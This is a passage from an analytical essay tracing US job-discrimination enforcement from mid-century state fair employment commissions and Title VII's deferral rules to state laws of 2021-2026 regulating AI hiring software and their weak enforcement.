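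Carle's best evidence of a direct link is the hotel case. George Cooper and Richard Sobol, two law professors who helped develop the legal argument in *Griggs*, discussed the hotel case's facts in a 1969 article. But the hotel case began after Congress had acted, so it cannot show that the federal agency learned the idea from the state commissions of the 1940s and 1950s. For the earlier period, Carle relies mainly on similar methods and a shared movement, which make influence likely but do not prove it.

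Graham's best evidence is the federal agency's own internal history, in which the agency conceded that judging employers by effects was hard to reconcile with Dirksen's word "intentionally", and that the courts, Congress and the agency would have to work the question out. Carle takes this as a sign that the agency was not simply ignoring Congress. That is fair, but the agency still adopted an interpretation it knew fitted the statute badly, which is close to Graham's accusation. Morenoff, in an earlier article for the Federalist Society, also quotes the agency as saying it had taken Title VII "a step further" than other agencies had taken other parts of the Act.

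In *From Direct Action to Affirmative Action*, Moreno opposes disparate impact, but traces demands for preferential hiring to decades before 1964 and accepts that the idea of institutional discrimination was present in the 1950s, "although not yet clearly articulated". This supports both Carle's view that the federal agency did not invent the idea and Graham's view that the states had not yet made it a legal rule.

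The states do not seem to have had a working doctrine for judging hiring rules by their effects by 1964. Kovarsky reviewed several other cases about tests and found none that had considered whether a test could itself be discriminatory. Only the Motorola examiner had ruled that one was, and his commission dropped that part of his ruling. The federal agency and the civil rights lawyers turned a vague idea into a rule that courts could apply, even though it went against what most senators thought they had voted for. Congress did not accept the rule until 1991.

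New York's commission could have tested much earlier in court whether hiring rules can be judged by their effects. Moreno points out that by avoiding litigation, the commission kept judges from limiting discrimination to cases of proven motive. But when the Senate took up the Motorola case, the bill's supporters therefore had no New York judgment to show that employers could tolerate a rule about effects.

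## How the Civil Rights Act of 1964 used and kept the state agencies

When Congress took up job discrimination in 1963, it could replace the state fair employment laws, exempt the states that had one, or add a federal law on top of them.

The case for replacing the state agencies rested on their record. Herbert Hill of the NAACP thought the state laws had failed and called for broad federal action, though he did not ask Congress to repeal them. Large employers had a different reason to prefer a single rule, since Continental Air Lines had just told the Supreme Court that it could not operate under many different ones. But repealing the state laws would have ended coverage of employers too small for the federal law, and it would have removed considerable enforcement capacity. The combined budgets of sixteen state commissions equaled about 70 percent of the $5.24 million that Congress gave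 the new federal commission for 1967.

Others wanted to exempt any state that had its own anti-discrimination law. This would have rewarded the states that acted first and spared their employers a second set of investigators. According to Bryenton, critics soon saw that unsympathetic state officials could use the exemption to evade the federal law. Mississippi, for example, could have kept federal investigators out by passing a statute with no penalties.

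Adding a federal law avoided both problems but raised the question of whether state or federal agencies should act first. Witherspoon made the best case for the states. He thought local agencies understood local conditions and had more influence over white business and political leaders than federal officials would. He also thought most state agencies, as they stood, could not make significant headway against job discrimination, so he wanted the federal government to focus on improving them. Congress followed his case for letting the states act first more fully than his call to improve their agencies.

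### How the federal commission lost its power to issue orders

In July 1963 the House labour committee approved a bill, H.R. 405, that would have created a federal board with the power to issue corrective orders, much like New York's commission. Downing (1965) describes what happened to it in *The Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a report written for members of Congress. The employment part of President Kennedy's civil rights bill covered only government contractors, federally funded work and the government's own jobs. In October a House subcommittee replaced that part with H.R. 405, which became Title VII. In November the full Judiciary Committee removed the power to issue orders, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would have to sue employers in federal court, where a judge would hear the case from the beginning.

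The House passed the bill 290 to 130 in February 1964, after adding a ban on sex discrimination that the Johnson administration had opposed. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster unless two-thirds of the senators present voted to end debate. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, came from Illinois, where the Motorola case was under way. He negotiated a substitute bill that could win enough Republican votes. On 10 June the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end debate, four votes more than it needed.

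Dirksen's substitute also took away the EEOC's right to sue. Workers would have to bring their own cases, and the Attorney General could sue only where an employer or union showed a "pattern or practice" of resisting the law. *Title VII* (1969), a review of the law's first three years, describes the procedures as "hastily worked out" in the Senate compromise.

Congress therefore gave the EEOC less power over employers than New York had given its commission in 1945. The EEOC could investigate and conciliate, but if an employer refused to settle, it could only refer the case to the Justice Department or tell the worker that he could sue. Bryenton saw this as a shift from treating discrimination as a public wrong to treating it as a private one.

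But New York had not let workers sue at all. Under Title VII, a worker whom the agency had failed could still go to a judge, who could appoint a lawyer for him and order the employer to hire him with back pay. Tierney (1973), in *Separate but Equal*, noted that critics had expected the federal system to fail because the EEOC could not issue orders, and he thought the number of favourable court decisions had proved them wrong. One of these was *Griggs*, which workers brought after the EEOC had failed to settle with Duke Power. Tierney was general counsel of Maryland's commission, which could issue orders, so he had no obvious reason to favour the federal system. His evidence is stronger on how the law developed than on what happened to ordinary complainants, who still had to find the time and often the money to sue.

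The Senate also changed the states' role. Under the House bill, the EEOC would have decided which state agencies were effective and agreed to leave certain kinds of cases to them. Many senators doubted that a federal agency would give up cases voluntarily. Dirksen wanted jurisdiction to "begin at the State level", and the substitute made the EEOC wait in every case where a state had a suitable law. Hubert Humphrey, who led the bill's supporters, called the result "a commonsense and just balance of Federal and State responsibility". The change also meant that workers in states with slow or timid commissions had to try those commissions first.

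### Sections 706, 709 and 708

Three sections of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 set out how the federal and state systems fit together.

Under the deferral rule in Section 706, the EEOC must first give a state agency time to act on a complaint. If a state banned the alleged practice and had an authority "to grant or seek relief", a worker had to wait 60 days after the state case began before filing a federal charge. The wait was 120 days in the first year of a new state law, presumably to let its agency get organised. The wait ended early if the state agency finished sooner.

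In 1966, the Black machinist's route to court depended on which of a large company's plants, in Buffalo, Racine or Atlanta, turned him away. In Buffalo and Racine he had to start with the state agency, and after sixty days he could turn to the EEOC. In Atlanta he could go to the EEOC at once, because Georgia still had no fair employment law. If the EEOC could not settle the case within another sixty days at most, he could sue. On paper he could be in court within about four months in New York, and sooner in Georgia.

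Section 709 let the EEOC cooperate with state agencies, pay them for their help, and make written agreements under which it would "refrain from processing a charge" in certain classes of cases. The EEOC had to cancel an agreement that no longer served "the interest of effective enforcement". Unlike deferral, these agreements were optional, and they kept part of the House's idea that the EEOC should judge how good a state agency was.

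If the EEOC paid states only for handling federal charges, a state agency could leave a complaint untouched for sixty days, wait for it to become a federal case, and then collect a fee for working on it. *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1968), the EEOC's own history, records that the lawyers who drafted its first rules noticed this problem. They advised that a state was helping to carry out Title VII whenever it handled a complaint under its own law, so the EEOC could pay it for acting promptly. The same reading later allowed the EEOC to give states general grants.

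Section 708 of the Act determines which state laws survive. It preserves every liability, duty and penalty under present or future state law, except under a law that "purports to require or permit" what Title VII forbids.

| State law | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | New York's law covers a workshop with ten employees, which is too small for Title VII | The workshop must obey New York's law |
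| Weaker | A state law exempts firms with fewer than 100 employees, and a firm in that state has 60 | The state law stands, but from July 1967 the firm must obey Title VII |
| Contradictory | South Carolina's old statute punishes textile mills for letting workers of different races share a room | The mill must integrate, and the state cannot punish it for doing so |

The weaker law survives because leaving a practice alone is different from authorising it. Firms of sixty must still obey federal law, but the state's exemption for them stands. If the state had instead passed a law entitling such firms to reject Black applicants, that law would "permit" an unlawful act, and federal law would override it.

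Some state laws on sex, as well as race, contradicted Title VII. Many states limited the hours that women could work or the weights they could lift. Legislatures meant to protect women, but these laws also gave employers a reason to refuse them well-paid jobs. The lawyers advising the EEOC in 1965 thought that Congress had meant to leave such laws alone, and suggested only checking whether employers used them as an excuse. Federal courts came to disagree. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the Southern Pacific railway could not rely on California's limits to reject a woman for a job, because the limits required what Title VII forbade, whatever the state's intent.

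### Deferral in practice

The EEOC opened in July 1965 and received about 200 charges a week in its first months, far more than it had expected. In three weeks it received about as many job complaints as New York's commission had in all of 1962. The comparison is uneven because the EEOC covered the whole country, but it suggests that the state commissions' small caseloads did not reflect a lack of grievances. Most of the early charges came from the South, and the NAACP had prompted more than a third of them because it wanted cases it could take to court.

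The EEOC fell behind almost immediately. By August 1968 the average case took 16 months, several times longer than the Act provided for. The EEOC blamed the number of charges, inexperienced investigators and its own poor management, but Congress also kept it short of money. For 1969 President Johnson asked for $13.1 million, the House approved about $6.9 million, and Congress settled on $8.75 million.

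Deferral was supposed to take some of this load off the EEOC, but that depended on the state agencies. By 1968 the EEOC deferred to agencies in 30 states in cases of race, religion or national origin, but to only 11 of them in cases of sex discrimination, which most state laws did not yet cover. Twelve states had no fair employment law. The EEOC refused to defer to Arizona, Oklahoma and Tennessee because their enforcement was inadequate, to New Hampshire because it had no agency, and to Idaho, Maine, Montana and Vermont because their laws provided only criminal penalties.

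The last group had some grounds to object, because section 706 also mentions state authorities that can "institute criminal proceedings". But the EEOC's legal advisers had recommended deferring only to specialised agencies that could either issue orders or go to court. This reading of the clause gave the EEOC back part of the power to judge state agencies that the Senate had tried to remove, and it gave states a reason to strengthen their laws. Iowa had relied on criminal penalties in 1964, but by 1968 it had a civil rights commission and was on the list. The EEOC's history does not record whether Iowa acted for that reason.

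Being on the list did not make an agency effective. In 1966 the EEOC paid for a study by eleven state and local agencies, which interviewed managers at 553 companies with 386,000 employees. About half the employers did not know that their state or city had a fair employment agency, and 91 percent planned no change in how they hired. This is some evidence against Elmer Carter's view that the state laws strengthened the position of willing managers, although an employer could know of the law without knowing of the agency. Follow-up programmes in New Jersey, Michigan and Philadelphia, run by three of the oldest and strongest agencies, placed no minority workers in jobs. The EEOC's history attributes this partly to "stodginess" in the older agencies and partly to too little money.

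The EEOC did better when it paid for results. In the next round it gave $502,981 to 39 programmes in 23 states, and by June 1968 they had placed 7,548 people in jobs. In Gary, Indiana, 683 Black women got white-collar jobs that had been closed to them. The average placement cost $218, about three times the federal share, so other funds must have covered the rest. A Chicago programme, run partly through the Illinois commission, found trucking employers with 1,000 openings and filled about 100. The EEOC conceded that the programmes had brought little permanent change in how employers hired.

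The EEOC's data may have helped the states more than its money. Title VII let the EEOC require large employers to report the race and sex of their workforce, but the Senate had limited its power to demand records in states with their own fair employment laws. The EEOC solved this by giving state agencies its employer reports for free in return for their agreement not to send the same employers a second survey. A state commission that had depended on complaints could now see which firms employed almost no Black workers. In its 1968 grants, the EEOC told agencies to pick 25 target employers from these reports and to start formal proceedings against any that refused to recruit more widely.

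This addressed the weakness that New York's commission had never fixed, and the EEOC's own results supported the approach. Of the first 58 charges its commissioners filed, 51 led to a finding of probable discrimination, more than double the rate for charges from workers. But the EEOC still had to send its commissioners' charges through the states. In 1968 it held well-publicised hearings on white-collar hiring in New York, then filed charges against several of the employers, but section 706 required it to refer the charges to New York's commission first.

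### The 1972 amendments and work-sharing

In 1972 Congress amended Title VII to let the EEOC sue private employers, but again rejected a proposal to let it issue orders. The amendments extended Title VII to employers with 15 or more workers and to state and local governments, which the original Act had exempted. They also required the EEOC to give "substantial weight" to a state agency's final findings.

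In 1972 the Supreme Court made deferral easier for workers, in *Love v. Pullman*. A Black railway porter had written to the EEOC, which passed his complaint to Colorado's commission and took it back when Colorado declined to act. Pullman argued that the porter should have gone to the state himself and then filed again with the EEOC. The Court disagreed, ruling that the EEOC could hold a charge in "suspended animation" while the state considered it. It saw no point in requiring a second filing from workers who had no lawyer.

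Federal money and standards seem to have improved some state agencies. Maryland's commission received 454 complaints from 1963 to 1968 and 426 in 1969 alone, after which the number roughly doubled each year. Between 1969 and 1971 its staff rose from eight to fifty and it gained the power to impose penalties. Tierney credited federal pressure and training with similar improvements more widely. By 1973, states that wanted to keep their federal role had a deadline for extending their laws to government workers. As the Maryland commission's lawyer, Tierney had an interest in showing that it had improved, but that doesn't easily explain the staff and complaint figures.

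Workers who got a bad result from a state agency could also sue in federal court. In *Cooper v. Philip Morris* (1972), a federal appeals court let Black workers recover money that Kentucky's commission had denied them. In 1982, the Supreme Court limited this route by holding that a worker who appealed the agency's decision to a state court and lost could not bring the same claim in federal court.

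Deferral also made it easy to miss the federal deadline. Since 1972, a worker in a state with an agency has had up to 300 days to file a federal charge, but that period includes the state's sixty days. If a worker waited until day 250 to file, the EEOC could not accept the charge until day 310, ten days too late, so the safe deadline was day 240.

Work-sharing agreements under section 709 removed most of the problem. A state agency agrees in advance to give up its sixty days for some types of charge, and the EEOC and the state divide the work between them. A charge filed with one agency usually counts as filed with both. In 1988 the Supreme Court approved such an agreement in a Colorado case where the worker had filed on day 290. The EEOC also pays state agencies for the joint cases they handle, and many now rely on this federal money for their ordinary running costs.

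### When a state goes further

Section 708 plainly protects a state law that covers more employers than Title VII does. It is harder to apply when a state gives a benefit to only one group of workers, because an employer can argue that the benefit is itself discrimination.

*California Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Guerra* (1987) was a case of this kind. California required employers to give women up to four months of unpaid leave when pregnancy or childbirth left them unable to work, and normally to let them return to the same job. In 1982 Lillian Garland, a receptionist at a Los Angeles bank, tried to come back from such a leave and learned that the bank had filled her job. She complained to the state agency. The bank went to federal court, arguing that California was forcing it to break federal law. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which amended Title VII, required employers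 to treat pregnant women "the same" as other employees with a similar ability to work. The bank did not promise other sick employees their jobs back, so it argued that promising this only to pregnant women would mean treating them better.

The Supreme Court ruled for California by six votes to three. Justice Marshall reasoned that Congress passed the 1978 law to end discrimination against pregnant workers and meant it to set "a floor beneath which pregnancy disability benefits may not drop". California and Congress shared the goal of letting women have children without losing their jobs. The bank could also obey both laws by offering the same leave to every temporarily disabled employee, so California's law did not require any act that Title VII made unlawful.

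Justice White, dissenting, read "the same" more literally than the majority did and thought Congress had ruled out preferential treatment whether or not it helped women. But he still had to explain why a state law that an employer could satisfy without discriminating should fall, since section 708 overrides only laws that require or permit a violation. Under the majority's reading, employers might have to extend the leave to everyone, and *Guerra* allows states to impose such costs. Bills to regulate AI now raise the same choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling.

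Because state laws survived, states could keep adding protections, some of which later became federal law. Pennsylvania's statute already covered age in 1964, and in the 1950s Massachusetts had barred employers from asking about age. Congress left age out of Title VII but told the Secretary of Labor to study age discrimination. In 1967 it passed the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which, like Title VII, gave state agencies the first sixty days to act on a complaint.

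Federal protection against job discrimination based on sexual orientation took much longer. Wisconsin banned such discrimination in 1982, and other states followed over the next decades, while bills in Congress failed. From 1982 to 2020, whether an employer could dismiss someone for being gay depended largely on the state. The states showed that such a law was workable, but the federal rule came from the Supreme Court, which held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that the ban on sex discrimination in Title VII of the 1964 Act already covered sexual orientation.

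### Federal retreat since 2025

The arrangement was based on the assumption that the federal government would push reluctant states forward. Since 2025 the federal government has instead cut back its own enforcement on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *Workplace nondiscrimination protections* (Marvin and Moore 2025) reports that the EEOC then told its staff to close every charge based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, without trying to settle it or prepare it for court. The paper is a guide for states from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions.

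The EEOC could stop pursuing disparate impact cases, but only Congress can take disparate impact out of Title VII. Workers whose charges the EEOC closes may still sue, though they lose its free investigation. Disparate impact cases need an investigation more than most, because rejected applicants, including those who suspect that hiring software screened them out, rarely have the employer's records on everyone else who applied.

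The EEOC has also put pressure on state agencies. According to Marvin and Moore, it withheld money from those that took on cases of gender identity discrimination. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, also threatened to decertify agencies that reached different conclusions from the EEOC's on gender identity or disparate impact. Marvin and Moore oppose these policies, and they do not say how much money the EEOC withheld or from which states. But the pressure is plausible because, they note, most state agencies depend significantly on federal payments, apart from those in a few large states such as New York and California.

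Federal officials can stop paying for a state agency's work, but they cannot repeal the law it enforces. Under section 708 a state may still ban disparate impact, protect groups that federal law leaves out, cover smaller employers and give workers more time to complain. An agency that lost its federal contract would keep the powers its own legislature had given it, but would need state money to use them. In many states those powers include issuing orders, which Congress never authorized the EEOC to do.

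States could also collect for themselves the workforce data they now get from Washington. In 2025, employers with 100 or more workers still had to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, but Marvin and Moore expected the agency to drop the requirement, and only California, Illinois and Massachusetts collected such data themselves. Without these data, a state agency would again rely largely on complaints to decide where to investigate, as New York's did in the 1940s.

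Many states would have to start from less. Marvin and Moore count 24 states whose laws protect more groups than federal law, and 19 whose laws protect fewer. Alabama's law covers only age. Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi have no agency to enforce such laws, and North Carolina has none that takes complaints from private employees. All four were among the twelve states that had no fair employment law in 1968. A private-sector worker in these four states who fails a biased hiring test has no state agency to turn to, and if the EEOC closes the charge, the worker can only find a lawyer and sue.

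## State AI laws and the agencies that enforce them, 2021 to 2026

New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021, and by 2026 Illinois, California, Texas and Colorado had also regulated AI that helps make decisions about people. California, New York and Illinois have separately regulated *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The frontier laws deal with dangers such as a model helping someone make a weapon, and barely address hiring. The laws on decisions about people are closer to the old fair employment laws, and in Illinois and California the agencies that succeeded the old fair employment commissions enforce them.

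Many of these laws treat the *developer* of an AI system, the company that builds it, differently from the *deployer*, the company that uses it to make decisions about people. If a hospital buys a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The fair employment commissions dealt almost entirely with employers. The Illinois commission, for example, pursued Motorola over its five-minute test but not the test's developers.

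### Five laws on decisions about people

| Law and date in force | Whom it covers | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (2023) | Employers and employment agencies using certain hiring or promotion tools | Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary, notify candidates | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Up to $500 for a first violation, then up to $1,500 each |
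| California, civil rights rules (October 2025) | Employers with five or more workers, and their agents | Avoid automated systems that discriminate, keep their data for four years | Civil Rights Department, or the worker in court | Back pay and damages |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (January 2026) | Employers with one or more workers | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect, tell workers about its use | Department of Human Rights and Human Rights Commission, or the worker in court | Back pay and damages |
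| Texas, HB 149 (January 2026) | Developers and deployers | Do not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general only | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending on whether the company could have cured it |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Developers and deployers | Notify people, explain adverse decisions, correct data, offer human review | Attorney general only | Up to $20,000 per violation |

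Suppose a warehouse company uses software that learned from past hires to favour applicants who live nearby. The neighbourhood is mostly white, so the software ranks Black applicants lower, although nobody intended it to. The company could be liable in Illinois, where the law judges AI by its effect and bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race. In California, it would have to show that the job requires what the software measures. The Texas act would not apply because it requires intent, which an unequal effect alone does not prove. In New York City, Local Law 144 would let the company keep using the software if it published the audit, however bad the result. In Colorado, the company would have to tell applicants about the software and explain their rejections. General discrimination law still applies in all five places, so a rejected applicant might win a case under it even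 where the AI law offers no claim.

The laws also differ on how large a part software must play in a decision before they apply. California has a second set of rules, under its consumer privacy law, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Those rules cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment, and only businesses above a certain size, such as those with about $28 million in annual revenue (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's act covers software that merely guides or assists a decision, if it materially influences the outcome, and applies to businesses of any size.

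Other states have passed narrower rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

### Enforcement in New York City

For an audit under Local Law 144, the auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects people from each group by the highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is $45/60 = 0.75$. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

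Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. A hospital that gives an interview slightly more weight than a software score can conclude that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell the city or the applicants.

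*Null Compliance* (2024) reported, about a year after enforcement began in July 2023, that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices telling applicants about the tool from only 13. Consumer Reports found similar proportions, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no hiring software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their software. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is true.

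Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but they are a poor guide to whether the tools that employers use treat groups roughly equally. An employer whose audit came out badly had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool, since publishing the result could help rejected applicants sue.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated the silent employers, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined whether it had. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local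 Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those cases are unconfirmed because the auditors also had trouble establishing which tools the law covered. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by borderline judgments, and much of the work was checking whether a company had posted an audit and a notice.

The department received two complaints about hiring tools in the law's first two years, whereas New York's old state commission had received hundreds of job complaints a year. Some people probably tried to complain to the city and failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. But most applicants would have had no reason to call. The machinist in Buffalo knew why the foreman had turned him away, whereas an applicant whom software ranks 140th usually hears nothing about the ranking. The notice to candidates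 was meant to address this problem, but hardly any employer in the 2024 study had posted one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department agreed to adopt most of them. Better handling of complaints would help, but the department would still have to look for employers that had quietly exempted themselves. New York's fair employment commission similarly did best when it chose its own targets.

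### How Colorado replaced its act

Colorado's first AI act went much further than New York City's law. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite written reservations. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems used in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law of its kind.

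Colorado's AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but after failing to amend it in their 2025 session, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes complaints that the act was too complex and costly for businesses. Governor Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement. He signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the act, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to start (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026).

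Colorado's new act focuses more on what a company tells people about a decision than on how the company prevents discrimination. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* attributes the change to business criticism of the old act's risk management and impact assessment requirements.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
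| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required every year | Dropped |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that the company uses AI | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | Required, with exceptions | Required, with human review only where "commercially reasonable" |
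| Small deployers | Partly exempt below 50 employees | No exemption for size |

Suppose a machinist applies to a factory in Pueblo, Colorado, in 2027, and software gives her a low score. The factory must already have posted a notice that it uses such software. If it rejects her and the score materially influenced the decision, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. She can then ask for the name of the software and its developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data the software used. If her record lists three years of experience instead of thirteen, she can have the error corrected. She cannot demand a change to the score, because the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions from the right to correction. She can also ask that a trained person with the power to overrule the decision review the evidence again.

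This would help her with a factual error. It would help her much less in discovering that the software scores women lower than men, because the factory does not have to test the software or tell her how other applicants fared. The 2024 act would not have entitled her to that information either, but it would have required the factory to look for the problem.

The new act does make it easier to hold developers responsible under existing discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) provides that if an AI system contributes to unlawful discrimination, the court must divide fault between the developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The act also voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a software company that sold the factory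 a biased program could not use the contract to make the factory pay the company's share of the damages.

### The attorney general's rules

The act applies only where software "materially influences" a decision, and the legislature left the attorney general to clarify the phrase. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two definitions. The broader one would cover any score that had more than a trivial effect on the decision, while the narrower one would exclude a score if other information played a significantly larger role.

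A recruiter might receive 200 résumés with a software score on each, read them all, interview twenty people and hire three with high scores. Under the broader definition, the scores would probably count, because she saw them before deciding and chose people who had scored well. Under the narrower definition, the company could argue that the résumés and interviews mattered much more. The department adopted the narrower definition in its interim draft of 6 October, which moved Colorado's rule closer to the New York City rule that let employers exempt themselves.

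The draft also has a safeguard that New York City's rules lack. If the recruiter saw the score and her decision matched it, the department will presume that the score influenced her, and the company must produce evidence that it did not. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may agree with the software for her own reasons. That is true, but only the company has evidence about how its recruiter decided. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant or the attorney general would have to prove how she decided. The presumption mainly burdens companies whose recruiters make their own judgments but keep no record of doing so.

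Consumer groups made the opposite complaint. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, said at the 26 October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The department had also asked in August who should be responsible for software that a staffing agency runs for an employer. The act does not specify this, and a large employer could easily hire through such an agency.

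Business groups also asked for more time. The act required the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, so companies might see the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them. In its cover letter, the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind the department, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

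### When Colorado can enforce its act

Even without that promise, Colorado could not enforce the act on its first day. In April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, the parties agreed to suspend enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge approved the agreement (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes Senate Bill 26-189. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. The attorney general cannot investigate or pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

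If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI has until 28 January 2027 to file. If the court then rules for Colorado on 31 March, the attorney general can act only on violations from 15 April onwards. A company that ignored the act from January to mid-April would never face a penalty from the attorney general for those months. The order does not affect the rest of Colorado law, so a worker could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim.

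The act also limits enforcement after the court rules. Before acting on a violation that a company could correct, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so, unless it violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Workers cannot sue under the act. The right to correct violations expires at the start of 2030, and so does the attorney general's duty to report each year how many cases the office has brought, because both are in the same subsection. Legislators will therefore get only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, unless they extend the duty.

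The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee to carry out the act. The money was for one year of writing rules, with nothing for later years, as Armstrong and Vivek (2026) show in *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, the legislature's nonpartisan estimate of an earlier version of the bill. The office would handle complaints alongside its other consumer complaints, as its resources allowed. The analysts assumed that companies would obey the law and that there would be few new cases.

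In 1962, Illinois gave its poorly funded fair employment commission about eight times as much, after adjusting for inflation. The comparison somewhat overstates the old commission's advantage, because Colorado's attorney general already has lawyers and investigators who can work on AI cases. But those lawyers and investigators also handle cases involving fraud, debt collectors and data breaches, and there is no separate budget for AI.

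### The successors of the old commissions

Illinois and California added AI to the work of agencies that had enforced civil rights law for decades. In 1980, Illinois replaced its Fair Employment Practices Commission, which had heard the Motorola case, with a Department of Human Rights that investigates complaints and a Human Rights Commission that judges them. Witherspoon had recommended a similar separation in 1965. California's commission, founded in 1959, became part of a Department of Fair Employment and Housing in 1980, which the state renamed the Civil Rights Department in 2022.

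The two Illinois agencies now enforce a statute that regulates hiring software based on its effects. The old commission declined to rule on that standard in the Motorola case. The statute also covers far smaller employers than the 1961 law did.

Texas had no fair employment law before 1964, and its attorney general enforces its AI act. New York City and Colorado had old civil rights agencies but gave enforcement of their AI rules to consumer-protection officials. In both places, a worker who suspects discrimination, not just a missing notice, has to go to another agency or to court. In Colorado that agency is the Civil Rights Division, which descends from the commission that ruled against Continental Air Lines. Colorado's AI act provides money for writing rules only to the consumer-protection office, which can punish an employer for failing to explain its software.

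### Do the agencies have the technical means?

To prove that hiring software discriminates, an agency must find out that the employer used it, then obtain and compare the results for each group. If the results are unequal, the parties then dispute whether the job requires what the software measures and whether a fairer method exists, as under *Griggs*.

Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, which helps with discovery. California's rules require employers to keep the data from automated systems for four years, which helps investigators compare outcomes across groups. An investigator with those data can calculate the impact ratios using little more than arithmetic, without knowing how the software works, although a proper case would also have to rule out chance.

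The technical difficulty comes later, when an employer claims that the software predicts good work. A program may combine hundreds of details from a résumé in ways that neither the employer nor the agency can easily explain. The law helps the agency by making the employer prove its claim. California's rules also let a court or agency consider whether the employer tested the software for bias, so employers have a reason to keep evidence ready. Finding a better alternative is harder, since the agency may need its own specialists to build or test one. New York's commission had a university's help with the sheet metal test, but an investigator today may also need the software company's training data.

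The developer often has the best information about an AI system. California's rules cover agents that screen applicants for an employer, so its Civil Rights Department can look beyond the employer in at least some cases. After receiving a complaint, Texas's attorney general can demand a description of an AI system's training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, which is useful because the office must prove intent. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about the kinds of training data used and the system's known limits. In August the department was still asking whether developers should have to disclose what testing they had done, or that they had done none.

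New York City's experience shows that technical powers matter little if an agency does not use its simpler ones. The Comptroller's auditors found that the city department's staff lacked the expertise to assess hiring tools and had not consulted the city's technology office. But the department had also missed things that anyone could have found by reading a company's website, and a machine-learning specialist would not have helped with complaints that never reached it.

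Workers who sued have so far done more than state agencies to test the law on hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, sued Workday under federal law, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it opened a route to Workday's records, which a rejected applicant would otherwise struggle to obtain. Workers in Illinois and California can also sue for discrimination under state law, whereas Texas and Colorado allow no private suits under their AI acts.

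### Laws on frontier developers

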